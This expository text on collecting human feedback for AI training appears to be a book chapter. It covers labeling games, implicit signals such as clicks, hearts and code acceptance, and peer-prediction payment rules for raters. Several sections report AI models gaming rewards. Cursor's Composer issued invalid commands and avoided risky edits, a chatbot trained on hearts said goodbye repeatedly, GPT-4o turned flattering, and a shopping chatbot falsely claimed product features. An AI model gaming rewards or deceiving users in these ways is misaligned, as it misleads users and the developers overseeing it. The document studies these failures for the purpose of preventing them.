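The designers of all these games assume that making the work fun is worth losing some control over it. In *Fight or Unite*, Goh, Ang and colleagues compared a cooperative labeling game, a competitive one and a plain tool for typing labels. Participants liked the games more, but those who used the plain tool seemed to produce better labels. A game can still be worthwhile if it attracts work that the designer could not afford to buy. In the first four months of the ESP Game, 33 people played more than 1,000 games each, which is over 50 hours of unpaid labeling each. A company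 that already pays its raters benefits less from a game, and should first check whether asking for careful judgments works better.

### When the obvious answer is "the longer one"

Raters comparing two AI answers can match on length without reading the answers, just as players can match on the word "house". Paying for fast matches makes this worse, so a designer who pays for agreement should at least remove the time pressure.

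Robertson and colleagues' program suggests a simple check. A designer can write a program that always picks the longer answer and count how often its choices match the raters' votes. Suppose, as in the earlier figures, that the longer draft is better 60% of the time and careful raters choose the better draft 80% of the time. If length does not affect their mistakes, the program would match 56% of careful votes. If half the raters always chose the longer draft, it would match 78% of all votes. A high figure doesn't prove that raters are lazy, because the longer answers in that collection may really be better. The designer would need trusted verdicts on some of the items to tell which explanation is right.

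Rare-answer scoring does not carry over to a choice between two options. Suppose raters choose the longer draft 60% of the time, so the designer pays $4.00 for a match on the longer draft and $6.00 for a match on the shorter one. Two raters who always choose the shorter draft will match every time and earn $6.00. The bonus has replaced one lazy habit with another, because the less popular option is just as easy to recognize as the popular one. (Peer-prediction rules that correct for chance agreement are a better fit for such choices.)

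A matching game works better when raters describe what is wrong with an answer, since there are many possible faults and the serious ones may be hard to find. If every match earns the same reward, two programmers reviewing a draft will both start with "too long". If unusual faults earn much more and nobody is in a hurry, they have a reason to look for one that nobody else has mentioned. A taboo list, preferably hidden from raters, could rule out "too long" as a comment, but they could still choose a draft by its length and give some other reason.

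However, an unusual comment can also be false, and for faults that someone can demonstrate, paying for proof is cheaper and safer than paying for agreement. The security hole from before is present in 20% of drafts, and a ten-minute search, worth $3.00 of a rater's time, finds it in half of those. If two raters search independently, both find a hole in only 5% of drafts, so each needs a bonus of more than $60 per match to make searching worthwhile. A single rater who had to prove the hole needed only a little over $30. Two raters paid for matching could also report a security hole in every draft and each collect the bonus every time without searching.

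## Reading judgments from ordinary use of an AI product

Search engines learned from their users long before chatbots did, by treating each click on a result as implicit feedback. A searcher who chooses badly wastes a few seconds on a useless page, so searchers have some reason to choose well.

But people also click on a result because it is at the top. In a controlled experiment, searchers trusted the highest positions too much. A page can therefore collect the most clicks just because the search engine already ranks it first, and if the engine counts clicks as votes, the page will stay there.

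Joachims (2007) found that clicks are difficult to read as absolute judgments of relevance because searchers favor the top results, but that comparisons drawn from clicks are reasonably accurate on average. For example, a searcher who skips the first two results and clicks on the third probably prefers the third. This inference is stronger because the searcher chose the third result despite the tendency to favor higher ones.

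Engineers can compare two ranking methods by *interleaving* them, which means merging their results into one list. In a common version, a coin toss decides which method supplies the first result. The methods then alternate, each adding its highest-ranked result that is not yet on the list. Each click counts for the method that supplied the clicked result. Both methods are equally likely to supply the top result, so users' tendency to click that result favors neither method.

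Interleaving the sentences of two AI answers would produce nonsense, so the closest equivalent is to show both answers in random order, as Copilot Arena does with its two code completions. Suppose 30% of users always take the top completion and the rest choose the better one 80% of the time. With random order, the first group picks the better completion half the time, so the better completion gets 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71% of the votes. Random order doesn't correct for any preference for longer completions, because a completion's length is the same in either position.

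Speed can also bias the votes. Chi and colleagues waited until both completions were ready before showing either, so that the faster model would not gain an advantage. Users were still less likely to accept either completion when a pair arrived slowly. Choosing faster pairs more often cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds, but some pairs of models were then compared more often than others.

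### What a careless user loses

A developer can learn little from a click or an edit without first deciding how to interpret it. Here are the most common interpretations, and what users lose if they act without thinking.

| What the user does | How a developer can read it | What a careless user loses |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a suggestion | The suggestion was good | Time spent fixing it later, if it is bad |
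| Edits or undoes it | The suggestion was bad, or the edited version is better | The work of replacing something good |
| Copies an answer | The answer was useful | Whatever a mistake costs where they use it |
| Rephrases the request | The last answer missed the point | The time to type and wait again |
| Leaves | The user was satisfied, or gave up | A better answer they might have got |
| Presses thumbs-up or thumbs-down | The answer was good or bad | Nothing |
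| Chooses between two drafts | The chosen draft is better | The difference in quality, if they use the draft |

A paid rater who wants to save effort clicks at random and still collects the money. Ordinary users are neither rewarded nor penalized for a careless thumbs-up or thumbs-down, so they save effort by ignoring the buttons. These ratings therefore include few lazy answers, but they come from a small and unusual group of users.

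If a product makes users choose between two drafts before they can continue, the quickest way to get on with their work is to click either one. Copilot Arena avoids this problem by letting programmers ignore both completions, but this leads to a low response rate. It served more than 4.5 million suggestions to collect its 11,604 votes.

### Training on the code that programmers keep

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, trains its models on what programmers do with their suggestions. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a simplified version of the reward. The model gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one they reject, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

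0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance that the programmer will accept it is at least 25%. The actual reward also depends on the suggestion's size.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Programmers therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer suggestions that they would have rejected.

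Acceptance shows only that a suggestion looked right when it appeared. Cursor also looks at what happens afterward for Composer, its model that edits files and runs commands. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they turn users' responses into rewards, update the model, test it for regressions and release it in about five hours. In a comparison on real users, edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

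During training, Composer also learned two ways to game the reward. It often issues commands to other software, for instance to read a file. Cursor originally threw out examples in which such a command was invalid, so Composer could avoid a bad score by issuing one. It began to produce invalid commands on tasks that it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting them as failures.

The second problem was harder to see. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it didn't write could not lower its score. Composer therefore learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Asking is often right, but nothing in the reward limited it, and the share of responses that contained edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the drop and changed the reward.

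The users did nothing wrong in either case. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are hard to hide from real users, because people with work to do complain when a model doesn't help. This is true of faults that users notice, but a security hole can stay in the codebase for months, and a reward based on whether edits last would count the insecure code as a success.

### Reading the user's next message

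Chatbot users often send follow-up messages, which can contain feedback on the previous response. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI model to classify user messages from WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations, leaving out the first message in each conversation. About 55% were new requests, 36% retried an earlier request with some feedback added, 7% repeated the request without adding anything, and fewer than 2% expressed praise.

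*WildReward* (2026) reports a lower figure for the same collection. In a sample of 10,000 follow-ups, about 82% contained no explicit feedback and 17% were negative. Much of the difference is probably because Jin and colleagues also counted clarifications and refinements of a request as feedback. A user who adds "make it rhyme" may be correcting a bad poem or may have just thought of rhyme.

The automatic labels are also unreliable. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message in 109 conversations by hand and compared their labels with those of a small OpenAI model. The model found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none.

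Praise is an especially poor guide to response quality. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for doing something it should have refused. Conversely, *WildReward* describes users who complain when a model correctly refuses a sensitive request. Both reactions are sincere, but training on them makes the model less safe.

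In *Learning through Discernment* (2026), an AI model first decides whether the user has given a clear verdict on the result, and scores the attempt from 0 to 100 only if they have. Silence, sarcasm, moving on without comment and thanking the assistant for its effort do not count as clear verdicts. Excluding these reactions loses data, but it keeps the model from scoring politeness as approval.

Developers can also learn from a complaint what to change. In one example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a user asks for only YES or NO, gets a whole sentence, and complains. The method compares the probability the model gives each word of its original answer with and without the complaint in its context. Words that the complaint makes less likely get a negative training signal, so the model can learn to keep "YES" and drop the rest.

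Jin and colleagues instead had a model rewrite the answer in light of the user's complaint, and trained it to prefer the rewrite to the original. An AI judge compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones, and the model won 32.5% of the comparisons before training and 52.0% after. But a model trained on rewrites made without seeing the complaint won 46.3%, so the complaints account for less than a third of the gain.

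Most of the gain also depended on using an existing reward model to filter out bad rewrites. With the filter, Jin and colleagues found that performance on conversations with real users rose by 23.4 points, compared with 2.5 points without it. The chat logs were therefore useful mainly in combination with a reward model trained on other data. Liu, Zhang and Choi found that a similar method helped on short questions written by researchers but not on longer, more complex ones.

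User messages can still contain information that a model would not supply by itself. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that when models revised an answer with the user's feedback, more of their improvements concerned content rather than style.

### Hearts, thumbs and goodbyes

Reactions such as hearts need no interpretation by another model, but they are rare, and users of Meta's AI chatbot add a heart to only about 0.1% of its messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with two others, for helpfulness and safety. They then tested versions of the chatbot trained with different weights on the heart prediction, each on at least a million prompts from real users.

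| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot said goodbye more often because users tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive a heart. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye again and again to a user who was still typing. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

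The 28% increase is small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 messages to 128, and it came with a 16% drop in the helpfulness score. Han and colleagues also found that the heart model was poor at telling true answers from false ones and sometimes penalized justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely reduced the bias against refusals, so they relied on the separate safety model to counteract it.

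When so few people react, the result depends heavily on who does. Suppose 100,000 people see a plain answer and 100,000 others see a flattering one. The plain answer satisfies 70% of its readers and the flattering one 60%, but 0.1% of satisfied readers give the plain answer a heart, compared with 0.3% for the flattering one. The plain answer gets 70 hearts and the flattering one gets 180. Asking a random sample of readers whether the answer helped would reduce this bias, provided that most of them reply, but collecting ten times as many hearts would not.

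Feedback also depends on what people use the product for. Hearts cluster in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, so a developer who optimizes for hearts gives those users more influence than people who ask for help with a spreadsheet. When Chi and colleagues compared Copilot Arena votes on website and server code with votes on algorithm problems, 31% of the win rates between models differed substantially.

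Meta found similar problems with user feedback on the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) tried to predict thumbs, hearts, written feedback and whether the user would reply within ten minutes. The share of positive reactions varied so much between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation that a reward model could score well by recognizing the type of conversation instead of judging the answer.

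The timing of feedback caused another bias. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, even when the question had made that answer possible. Reward models trained on thumbs therefore favored long answers over questions. Cursor's model had the opposite problem. It asked too many questions because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Whether asking a question raises a model's reward depends on where the developer records that reward, and neither product credited questions for the results they led to.

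After a failed release, Nie and colleagues decided that these signals were unsuitable as a direct training reward. Their reward model had scored that release's answers higher in about 70% of comparisons, yet users' engagement fell. They now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning that the model is exploiting the reward. They rely mainly on comparisons by trained annotators and use predicted reactions only to help select good answers for the model to imitate.

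Engagement has a similar weakness because it measures how much people use a chatbot, and they may keep using one that does them no good.

### The ChatGPT update that users liked

OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update on April 24 and 25, 2025, and began to withdraw it on April 28. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests. A small group of users had tried it in an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It trusted the users' response despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

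The A/B test relied partly on thumbs ratings, which were also one of the new training rewards. If users give flattering answers better ratings, training on those ratings makes the model more flattering, and the same users then rate it higher in the test. Developers therefore need to test a model with a different kind of feedback from the one they used to train it.

OpenAI did not establish how much of the flattery came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the GPT‑4o update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

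More careful users would not have prevented this. Someone who asks whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant might read two answers closely and prefer the one that calls the plan brave and well thought out. Their judgment is honest and took effort, but they made it before they could know how the advice would turn out.

### Asking again once the result is known

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether feedback improves when people give it after learning the result. Their chatbot advised shoppers who needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. Only the chatbot could see the full product details.

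One version of the chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from *hindsight* ratings, given after the shopper had made a choice and seen its simulated consequences. In both cases, an AI model played the shopper and gave the ratings. As the first version trained, satisfaction rose but the shopper's actual benefit fell, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked.

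Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use the two chatbots. Each person rated the service once after deciding whether to buy, and again after buyers learned whether the product met their requirement. Benefit was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. A suitable product scored up to 1, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
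|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. It would have needed to ask again after the product arrived.

The simulation can be imperfect, but it must predict the outcome without using the chatbot's claims, so that a false promise cannot improve the result the rater sees. It must also include the consequences that matter. A simulation can show whether a television has 8K resolution, but simulating someone's career after they follow a chatbot's advice would be mostly guesswork.

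### When the kept draft fails its tests

The programmer with two drafts of a bug fix can judge them with hindsight within the hour. Suppose they glance at both, keep the first, and run the project's automated tests 40 minutes later. The tests fail, so they delete the code and ask the assistant to try again. A system that records only acceptance would count this as a preference for the first draft, but one that also tracks whether code survives, as Cursor does, would record the deletion, which shows that the draft was bad.

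If the draft the programmer chose fails its tests, the second draft was not necessarily better. If each draft independently passes 60% of the time, the second would also fail in 40% of these cases, so reversing the vote would often reward another broken draft. This would happen even more often if the task is so hard that drafts tend to fail together. Running the tests on both drafts takes little computer time and shows whether the second one passes. When both pass, the programmer's choice is still useful because it may reflect things the tests do not cover, such as whether the code is easy to read.

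However, test results can arrive too late to use for training. Tab's training method needs data from the current version of the model, and Cursor takes only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data on it. By the time an overnight test finishes, Cursor has already replaced the version being tested. The programmer may also have changed the code, so the draft may not have caused a failure. A developer can use quick signals for frequent small updates and delayed ones to check whether those updates helped.

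Better assistants also give the programmer less reason to compare the drafts. Careful comparison costs $0.60, and it beat a coin flip when a wrong choice meant ten minutes of debugging. If the assistant can repair a failed draft in two minutes, a wrong choice costs only $0.60, and careful comparison saves $0.18 on average, less than it costs. A sensible programmer will then keep either draft and run the tests to see whether it works. Acceptance then says almost nothing about which draft is better, but the test result is as informative as before.

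### Telling users that their actions count

Users who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button know they are giving an opinion, but those who copy an answer or close a window may not know that a company treats this as a judgment and trains on it. The academic projects were relatively open about collecting data in exchange for their service. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations. Copilot Arena's users could keep their code private, but the researchers still recorded the vote, the waiting time, the file type and the length of each completion.

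Secrecy gives the data some protection, because people cannot game a measure they don't know exists. But most users would have little reason to game it even if they knew, since they aren't paid for their feedback and one person's clicks have almost no effect on a model trained on feedback from millions of people. Jin and colleagues expect users to write more comments if they know a model learns from them. If the model adapts to each user separately, users also benefit from giving honest feedback.

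Users gain an incentive to misreport their judgments when someone rewards the recorded action. For example, an employer who treats accepted suggestions as proof of productivity gives programmers a reason to accept everything and delete it later. People who want a particular model or opinion to win also have a reason to misreport. For everyone else, a developer can explain which actions it records and let users opt out with little risk to data quality. Opting out makes the remaining users less representative, so the developer should check whether those who opt out use the product differently.

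## Scoring raters against one another

The programmer who keeps a draft finds out within the hour whether it works, but an annotator who reviews drafts for a living never does, so the designer has to give the annotator another reason to be careful. When trusted verdicts are scarce, the designer can only compare a rater's answers with those of other raters.

### Paying for a match

Output agreement, the simplest rule, gives raters one point when their answers match, and the designer doesn't need to know anything about the items. Suppose two annotators separately mark drafts as "works" or "fails", and half the drafts work. Careful annotators who are right 80% of the time and make independent errors score 0.68 points per draft on average, while two who always answer "works" score 1.

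The rule can also lead careful annotators to hide the faults they find. Suppose 90% of drafts work. Out of 100 drafts, a careful annotator correctly flags 8 of the 10 bad ones and wrongly flags 18 of the 90 good ones. An equally careful partner would flag 10 of those 26. An annotator who has found a fault therefore has a 62% chance of matching their partner by answering "works", but only 38% by reporting the fault.

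Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, prove that output agreement has an equilibrium in which raters give the best answer according to their common knowledge, meaning what both know, both know that the other knows, and so on. This is good enough for labeling a picture of a dog, but not for reporting a security hole that only one of the two annotators would notice.

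### Paying for what an answer predicts

Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser solved the problem of rare answers in 2005 by treating each report as a forecast of the partner's report. Witkowski and Parkes, in *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior*, write the payment to rater i as

u = R(p(xᵢ), xⱼ).

Here xᵢ is the rater's report, xⱼ is the partner's, and p(xᵢ) is the forecast of xⱼ derived from xᵢ. R is a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which an honest forecast scores highest on average. One such rule is the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to the actual outcome.

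When 90% of drafts work, an annotator who thinks a draft works should expect a careful partner to agree 78% of the time. One who thinks it fails should expect the partner to answer "works" 62% of the time. With 1.53 added to every payment to avoid negative amounts, the logarithmic rule pays:

| Annotator's report | Partner says "works" | Partner says "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| "Works" | 1.29 | 0 |
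| "Fails" | 1.05 | 0.58 |

An annotator who has found a fault now expects 0.87 for reporting it and 0.79 for hiding it. If the partner is honest, the annotator does best by reporting honestly, whichever answer they have reached.

However, the designer must know in advance how often each answer is right and how accurate raters are. Miller and colleagues suggested estimating this from past ratings, but Witkowski and Parkes point out that this is circular. If people already rated honestly without the payments, the payments are unnecessary, and if they didn't, the estimates are wrong.

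Annotators can also earn the most by agreeing without doing the work. Two who always answer "works" earn 1.29 each, while a careful, honest pair averages 0.97. *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues, 2016) cites a proof by Jurca and Faltings that, with one item, two raters and two possible answers, any rule that makes honesty an equilibrium also has an uninformative equilibrium that pays more. *Learning and Strongly Truthful Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2020) notes that with many raters per item, a modified version of the rule can make honesty pay more than any other equilibrium, but the designer must still know all the probabilities.

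### Asking raters to predict one another

Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) gets the missing probabilities from the raters. Each rater gives an answer and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. A rater who gives answer k scores

ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σₘ x̄ₘ ln(yₘ / x̄ₘ),

where x̄ is the actual share of raters giving an answer, ȳ is the (geometric) average of their predictions, y is the rater's own prediction, and α sets the weight on predicting well. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

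Suppose 90% of drafts work, but this one fails. About 80% of careful annotators will say it fails, but because faults are rare, they predict on average that only 34% will. "Fails" is more common than predicted, so that answer scores ln(0.80/0.34), or about 0.85. Annotators can therefore report a fault even when they expect to be in the minority.

The guarantee requires a very large number of raters per item, which few companies can afford. Witkowski and Parkes developed a robust version that works with three or more raters and two possible answers. It takes another rater's prediction pⱼ, moves it up by δ if rater i answers "fails" and down by δ if they answer "works", and scores the result against a third rater's answer rₖ. Rater i's own prediction pᵢ earns a second score:

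S(pⱼ ± δ, rₖ) + S(pᵢ, rₖ).

S is another proper scoring rule. If p is the predicted probability that the third rater answers "fails", S gives a score of 2p − p² when that rater does and −p² otherwise. An honest answer moves the borrowed prediction in the right direction. But Dasgupta and Ghosh point out that the robust version gives the highest possible score when everyone gives the same answer. If all raters answer "fails" and predict that everyone else will too, their predictions are perfect.

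In a different design, Witkowski and Parkes ask each rater to predict another rater's opinion before and after seeing the item, and infer the rater's own opinion from the change. This works even if raters start with different beliefs. A designer could ask annotators how likely a colleague is to approve a draft, once after reading the task description and again after reading the draft. Shnayder and colleagues doubt that such rules will be popular, because people are bad at reasoning about probabilities and the forms are cumbersome.

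Predictions can also reward effort when raters have something at stake in the result. In peer selection, the people who submit proposals also judge one another's. The usual safeguard is that reviewers' judgments cannot affect their own chances of winning, so they gain nothing by marking down rivals. *PeerBTS* (Lyon, Lev and Mattei, 2026) proves that this safeguard also removes the reward for effort, because reviewers who care only about winning then have no reason to read the proposals.

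Lyon and colleagues therefore ask reviewers to predict how many others will approve each proposal, and reserve some winning places for reviewers who score well under the robust truth serum. For example, the organizers of a contest with 20 places could award 18 to the proposals with the best reviews and 2 to the reviewers with the highest scores. Some places may then go to weaker proposals, and if the same people win both ways, the contest will have fewer than 20 winners.

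### Subtracting the matches that take no work

Dasgupta and Ghosh removed the advantage of lazy agreement by having each rater judge several items. Their rule pays

R = A − B,

where A is 1 if two raters match on an item they share and 0 otherwise. B measures how often they would match anyway. In the simplest version, B is 1 if the rater's answer on a second item matches the partner's answer on a third, and 0 otherwise.

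Two careful annotators give the same answer on the same draft with probability 0.68. On different drafts, they give the same answer with probability 0.50, because both answers are equally likely and the drafts are independent. Their average score is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18.

| The two annotators | Match on the same draft | Match on different drafts | Output agreement | Multi-item score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
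| Both careful | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.18 |
| One careful, one always "works" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both flip coins | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Both always "works" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

For two answers, Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that full effort and honest reporting are an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium pays more. The designer doesn't need to know how accurate each rater is, only that careful raters do better than chance. (Two raters who both reverse every answer also score 0.18, but they have to do the same work and coordinate as well.)

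The designer multiplies the score by a payment large enough to cover the cost of effort. If a careful judgment costs $0.60, a point must be worth more than $0.60/0.18, or $3.33. When 90% of drafts work, careful annotators' judgments of different drafts match 61.5% of the time, so their score falls to about 0.065 and a point must be worth more than $9.26. Paying raters this way is therefore expensive when faults are rare, which is often when a designer most wants to find them.

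Scores on single items also vary a lot. In the balanced case, a careful annotator loses a point on 16% of items through bad luck. Adding one point to every score, as Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest, prevents negative payments, but two annotators who always answer "works" would then each earn at least $3.33 per item without doing any work. Paying annotators their total after a large batch costs less, because a careful annotator's total will rarely be negative.

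When annotators compare two drafts, the designer can remove one lazy strategy without any subtraction by randomizing the order of the drafts separately for each annotator. Two annotators who always pick the left one will then choose the same draft only half the time.

### Why lazy agreement remains an equilibrium

Raters gain nothing from lazy agreement under the multi-item rule, but it is still an equilibrium. If your partner always answers "works", they give the same answer on the shared draft as on any other draft. A and B then cancel out on average whatever you report, so reading the draft would take effort and gain you nothing.

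Waggoner and Chen show that any rule for paying raters based on one another's answers has an equilibrium in which every rater ignores the items, provided the number of possible answers is finite. If all raters ignore the items, the payment rule defines an ordinary game in which each player picks an answer and the combination of answers determines what everyone earns. Any such game with a finite number of answers has at least one equilibrium, possibly one in which players choose at random. Knowing what an item looks like doesn't help a rater in this game, because nobody else's answer depends on it. The same behavior is therefore an equilibrium of the original scheme.

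They also prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly better than every alternative for all kinds of raters, unless the rule is designed with knowledge of what the raters know. If an expert annotator can recognize security holes and the other annotators can't, the others will give the same answers whether or not there is a hole. A payment that depends only on those answers and the expert's own report therefore cannot give the expert a reason to report "hole" when there is one and "no hole" when there isn't.

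A designer can, however, make honest work the best-paid equilibrium, so that raters gain nothing by agreeing on a lazy convention. Whether raters reach that equilibrium depends on what they expect of one another. If a point is worth $5, careful judgment earns an average of $0.90 with a careful partner and nothing with a lazy one, so the pay covers the $0.60 of effort only if at least two-thirds of partners are careful. At $10 a point, one-third is enough.

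Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, simulated raters who gradually switch to whatever pays better. Under output agreement, populations that started out mostly honest could still end up giving one answer to everything, and the rule of Miller and colleagues had similar problems. Under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule with two answers, they became honest from almost any starting point. The simulations didn't include the cost of effort, which would make the lazy outcome harder to leave. (Experiments with real people give a more mixed picture.)

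### More than two answers

When raters choose among more than two labels, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule can reward them for merging categories. Suppose annotators label AI answers "correct", "minor error" or "major error", and the true shares are 40%, 30% and 30%. Annotators recognize a correct answer 80% of the time and otherwise pick either kind of error equally often. When there is an error, they identify its type 50% of the time, mistake it for the other type 40% of the time, and miss it 10% of the time. Honest annotators score about 0.18. If they agree to report every error they see as minor, they score about 0.24.

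This happens because an annotator who sees a minor error becomes more confident that their partner will report a major one. Shnayder and colleagues' *correlated agreement* rule therefore counts such pairs as matches. For each pair of answers i and j, it uses

Δᵢⱼ = P(i, j) − P(i)P(j),

the difference between how often two honest raters give these answers to the same item and how often they would do so on different items. If Δᵢⱼ is positive, the pair scores 1, and otherwise 0. The payment is the score on a shared item minus the score on two different items, as before. The designer needs to know only which of these differences are positive, and can estimate this from the raters' own reports if there are enough of them.

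Under this rule, honest annotators in the example also score about 0.24, so blurring the two kinds of error no longer raises their score, but it doesn't lower it either. The rule guarantees that no strategy scores higher than honesty and that ignoring the items scores strictly lower. According to *The Limits of Multi-task Peer Prediction* (2021), honesty is strictly best if no two answers have the same pattern of positive and negative differences. "Minor error" and "major error" have the same pattern here, so a designer who needs that distinction must encourage it some other way.

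Shnayder and colleagues checked how often the simpler rule would be safe, using 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses. The necessary condition held for about a third of the questions with three-option rubrics and for none with four or five options. A designer who uses a five-point scale will therefore probably need correlated agreement.

### Four items and no prior knowledge

Kong (2019), in *Dominantly Truthful Multi-task Peer Prediction with a Constant Number of Tasks*, found a rule that requires no knowledge of these correlations and works with only 2C shared items, where C is the number of possible answers. The designer splits the shared items into two groups and makes a table M for each, counting how often the two raters gave each combination of answers. The payment is

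det(M₁) × det(M₂).

When there are two possible answers, the determinant (det) is the number of drafts both raters mark "works" times the number both mark "fails", minus the product of the counts for the two kinds of disagreement. If both raters always answer "works", the determinant is zero. The rule multiplies two determinants, so raters with opposite tastes also receive a positive payment, because both of their determinants are negative.

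Kong proves that honesty gives a rater the highest expected payment whatever strategies the others use, and that no combination of strategies pays more than everyone being honest. If at least three raters are informative, the rule's scores also rank raters by how informative their answers are, without using trusted verdicts. The proofs assume that raters don't communicate, that the items look alike beforehand, and that each rater treats every item the same way.

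Small batches make the payments very noisy. With four drafts, the determinant for each pair of drafts averages 0.18 for careful annotators, so the average payment is 0.18², or about 0.03 points. About 92% of batches pay nothing. Four careful judgments cost $2.40, so a point would have to be worth more than $74 for the average payment to exceed that cost.

The formula also lets raters who know how the designer will pair the drafts earn the same expected payment for half the reading. They can read one draft in each pair and give the opposite answer for the other. If they read both, their answers differ half the time, and the determinant averages 0.36 in those cases and is zero in the rest, or 0.18 overall. If they read one and reverse the answer, their answers always differ, and the determinant averages 0.18. Kong's guarantee doesn't cover this shortcut, because it assumes that forming an opinion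 takes no effort and that raters use the same strategy for every item. The designer can make the shortcut less profitable by pairing the drafts at random after the raters have submitted their reports.

Frongillo (2026), in *Joint-task truthfulness of the DMI mechanism*, studied raters who see a whole batch before answering. Honesty is still an equilibrium, because it remains a best response when partners treat every item alike. But two raters who ignore the content of four items and both report "works, fails, works, fails" earn 1 point every time, while honest raters average only a quarter of a point, even if they never make a mistake. Kong's rule therefore requires that each rater see the items in a separate random order. This prevents the trick unless the raters can sort the items the same way, such as by title.

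### Raters who want a bonus

All these guarantees are about average scores, but raters often care about something else, such as reaching a company's cutoff for a bonus or, if they are students, getting an A. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (Zhang, Pennock and colleagues, 2025) shows that honesty can then stop being the best strategy.

One example is the peer truth serum, which gives a rater 1/f points for matching another rater on an answer that raters usually give with frequency f. When 90% of drafts work, careful annotators answer "fails" 26% of the time, so a match on "fails" earns 1/0.26 = 3.85 points and a match on "works" earns 1.35. With a careful partner, an annotator averages 1.17 points by answering honestly and 1 point by always answering "fails". But if the company pays a bonus only for scores above 3, always answering "fails" is better, because it earns 3.85 points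 26% of the time, compared with 10% for honest answers.

Zhang and colleagues ask for a stronger guarantee, that an honest rater is at least as likely as a dishonest one to reach any given score. Honesty is then best for anyone who prefers higher scores. They found that no existing rule meets this standard without strong assumptions about how raters' opinions are related.

The simplest remedy is to turn the score into a chance of winning a fixed prize. A rater can then improve that chance only by raising their expected score. But this adds luck, so winning is a weaker measure of how well someone worked. Splitting the items into groups and holding a separate lottery for each reduces the effect of luck.

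They also propose *enforced agreement*, a new rule for tasks with two possible answers. The designer decides how many times each answer should appear in a batch. If a rater gives one answer too often, the system changes randomly chosen copies of it to the other answer, and then pays for matches. For example, if a batch of ten must contain five of each answer and a rater always says "works", the system flips five of their answers, leaving them with a 50% match rate. In simulations, requiring equal numbers usually distinguished effort from guessing better than other rules that meet the stronger standard. But if two raters saw the items in the same order, alternating "works" and "fails" would defeat this rule too, because that pattern already contains five of each.

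### When quality is a matter of degree

A rater who answers "good" or "bad" usually has a more precise opinion. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, model this opinion as a number and ask where raters will set the cutoff between the two answers. In their main example, the number is the item's quality plus the rater's own error, each following a bell curve centered on zero.

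Suppose the designer uses output agreement and asks raters to answer "good" when their impression is above 0.1. A rater whose impression is 0.11 should say "good", but their partner has only a 48% chance of also being above 0.1, so "bad" pays better. Once such raters switch, the effective threshold rises to perhaps 0.13, and raters just above that have the same reason to switch. Eventually everyone answers "bad", even if nobody is lazy or plans it. Likewise, if the threshold starts below zero, everyone ends up answering "good".

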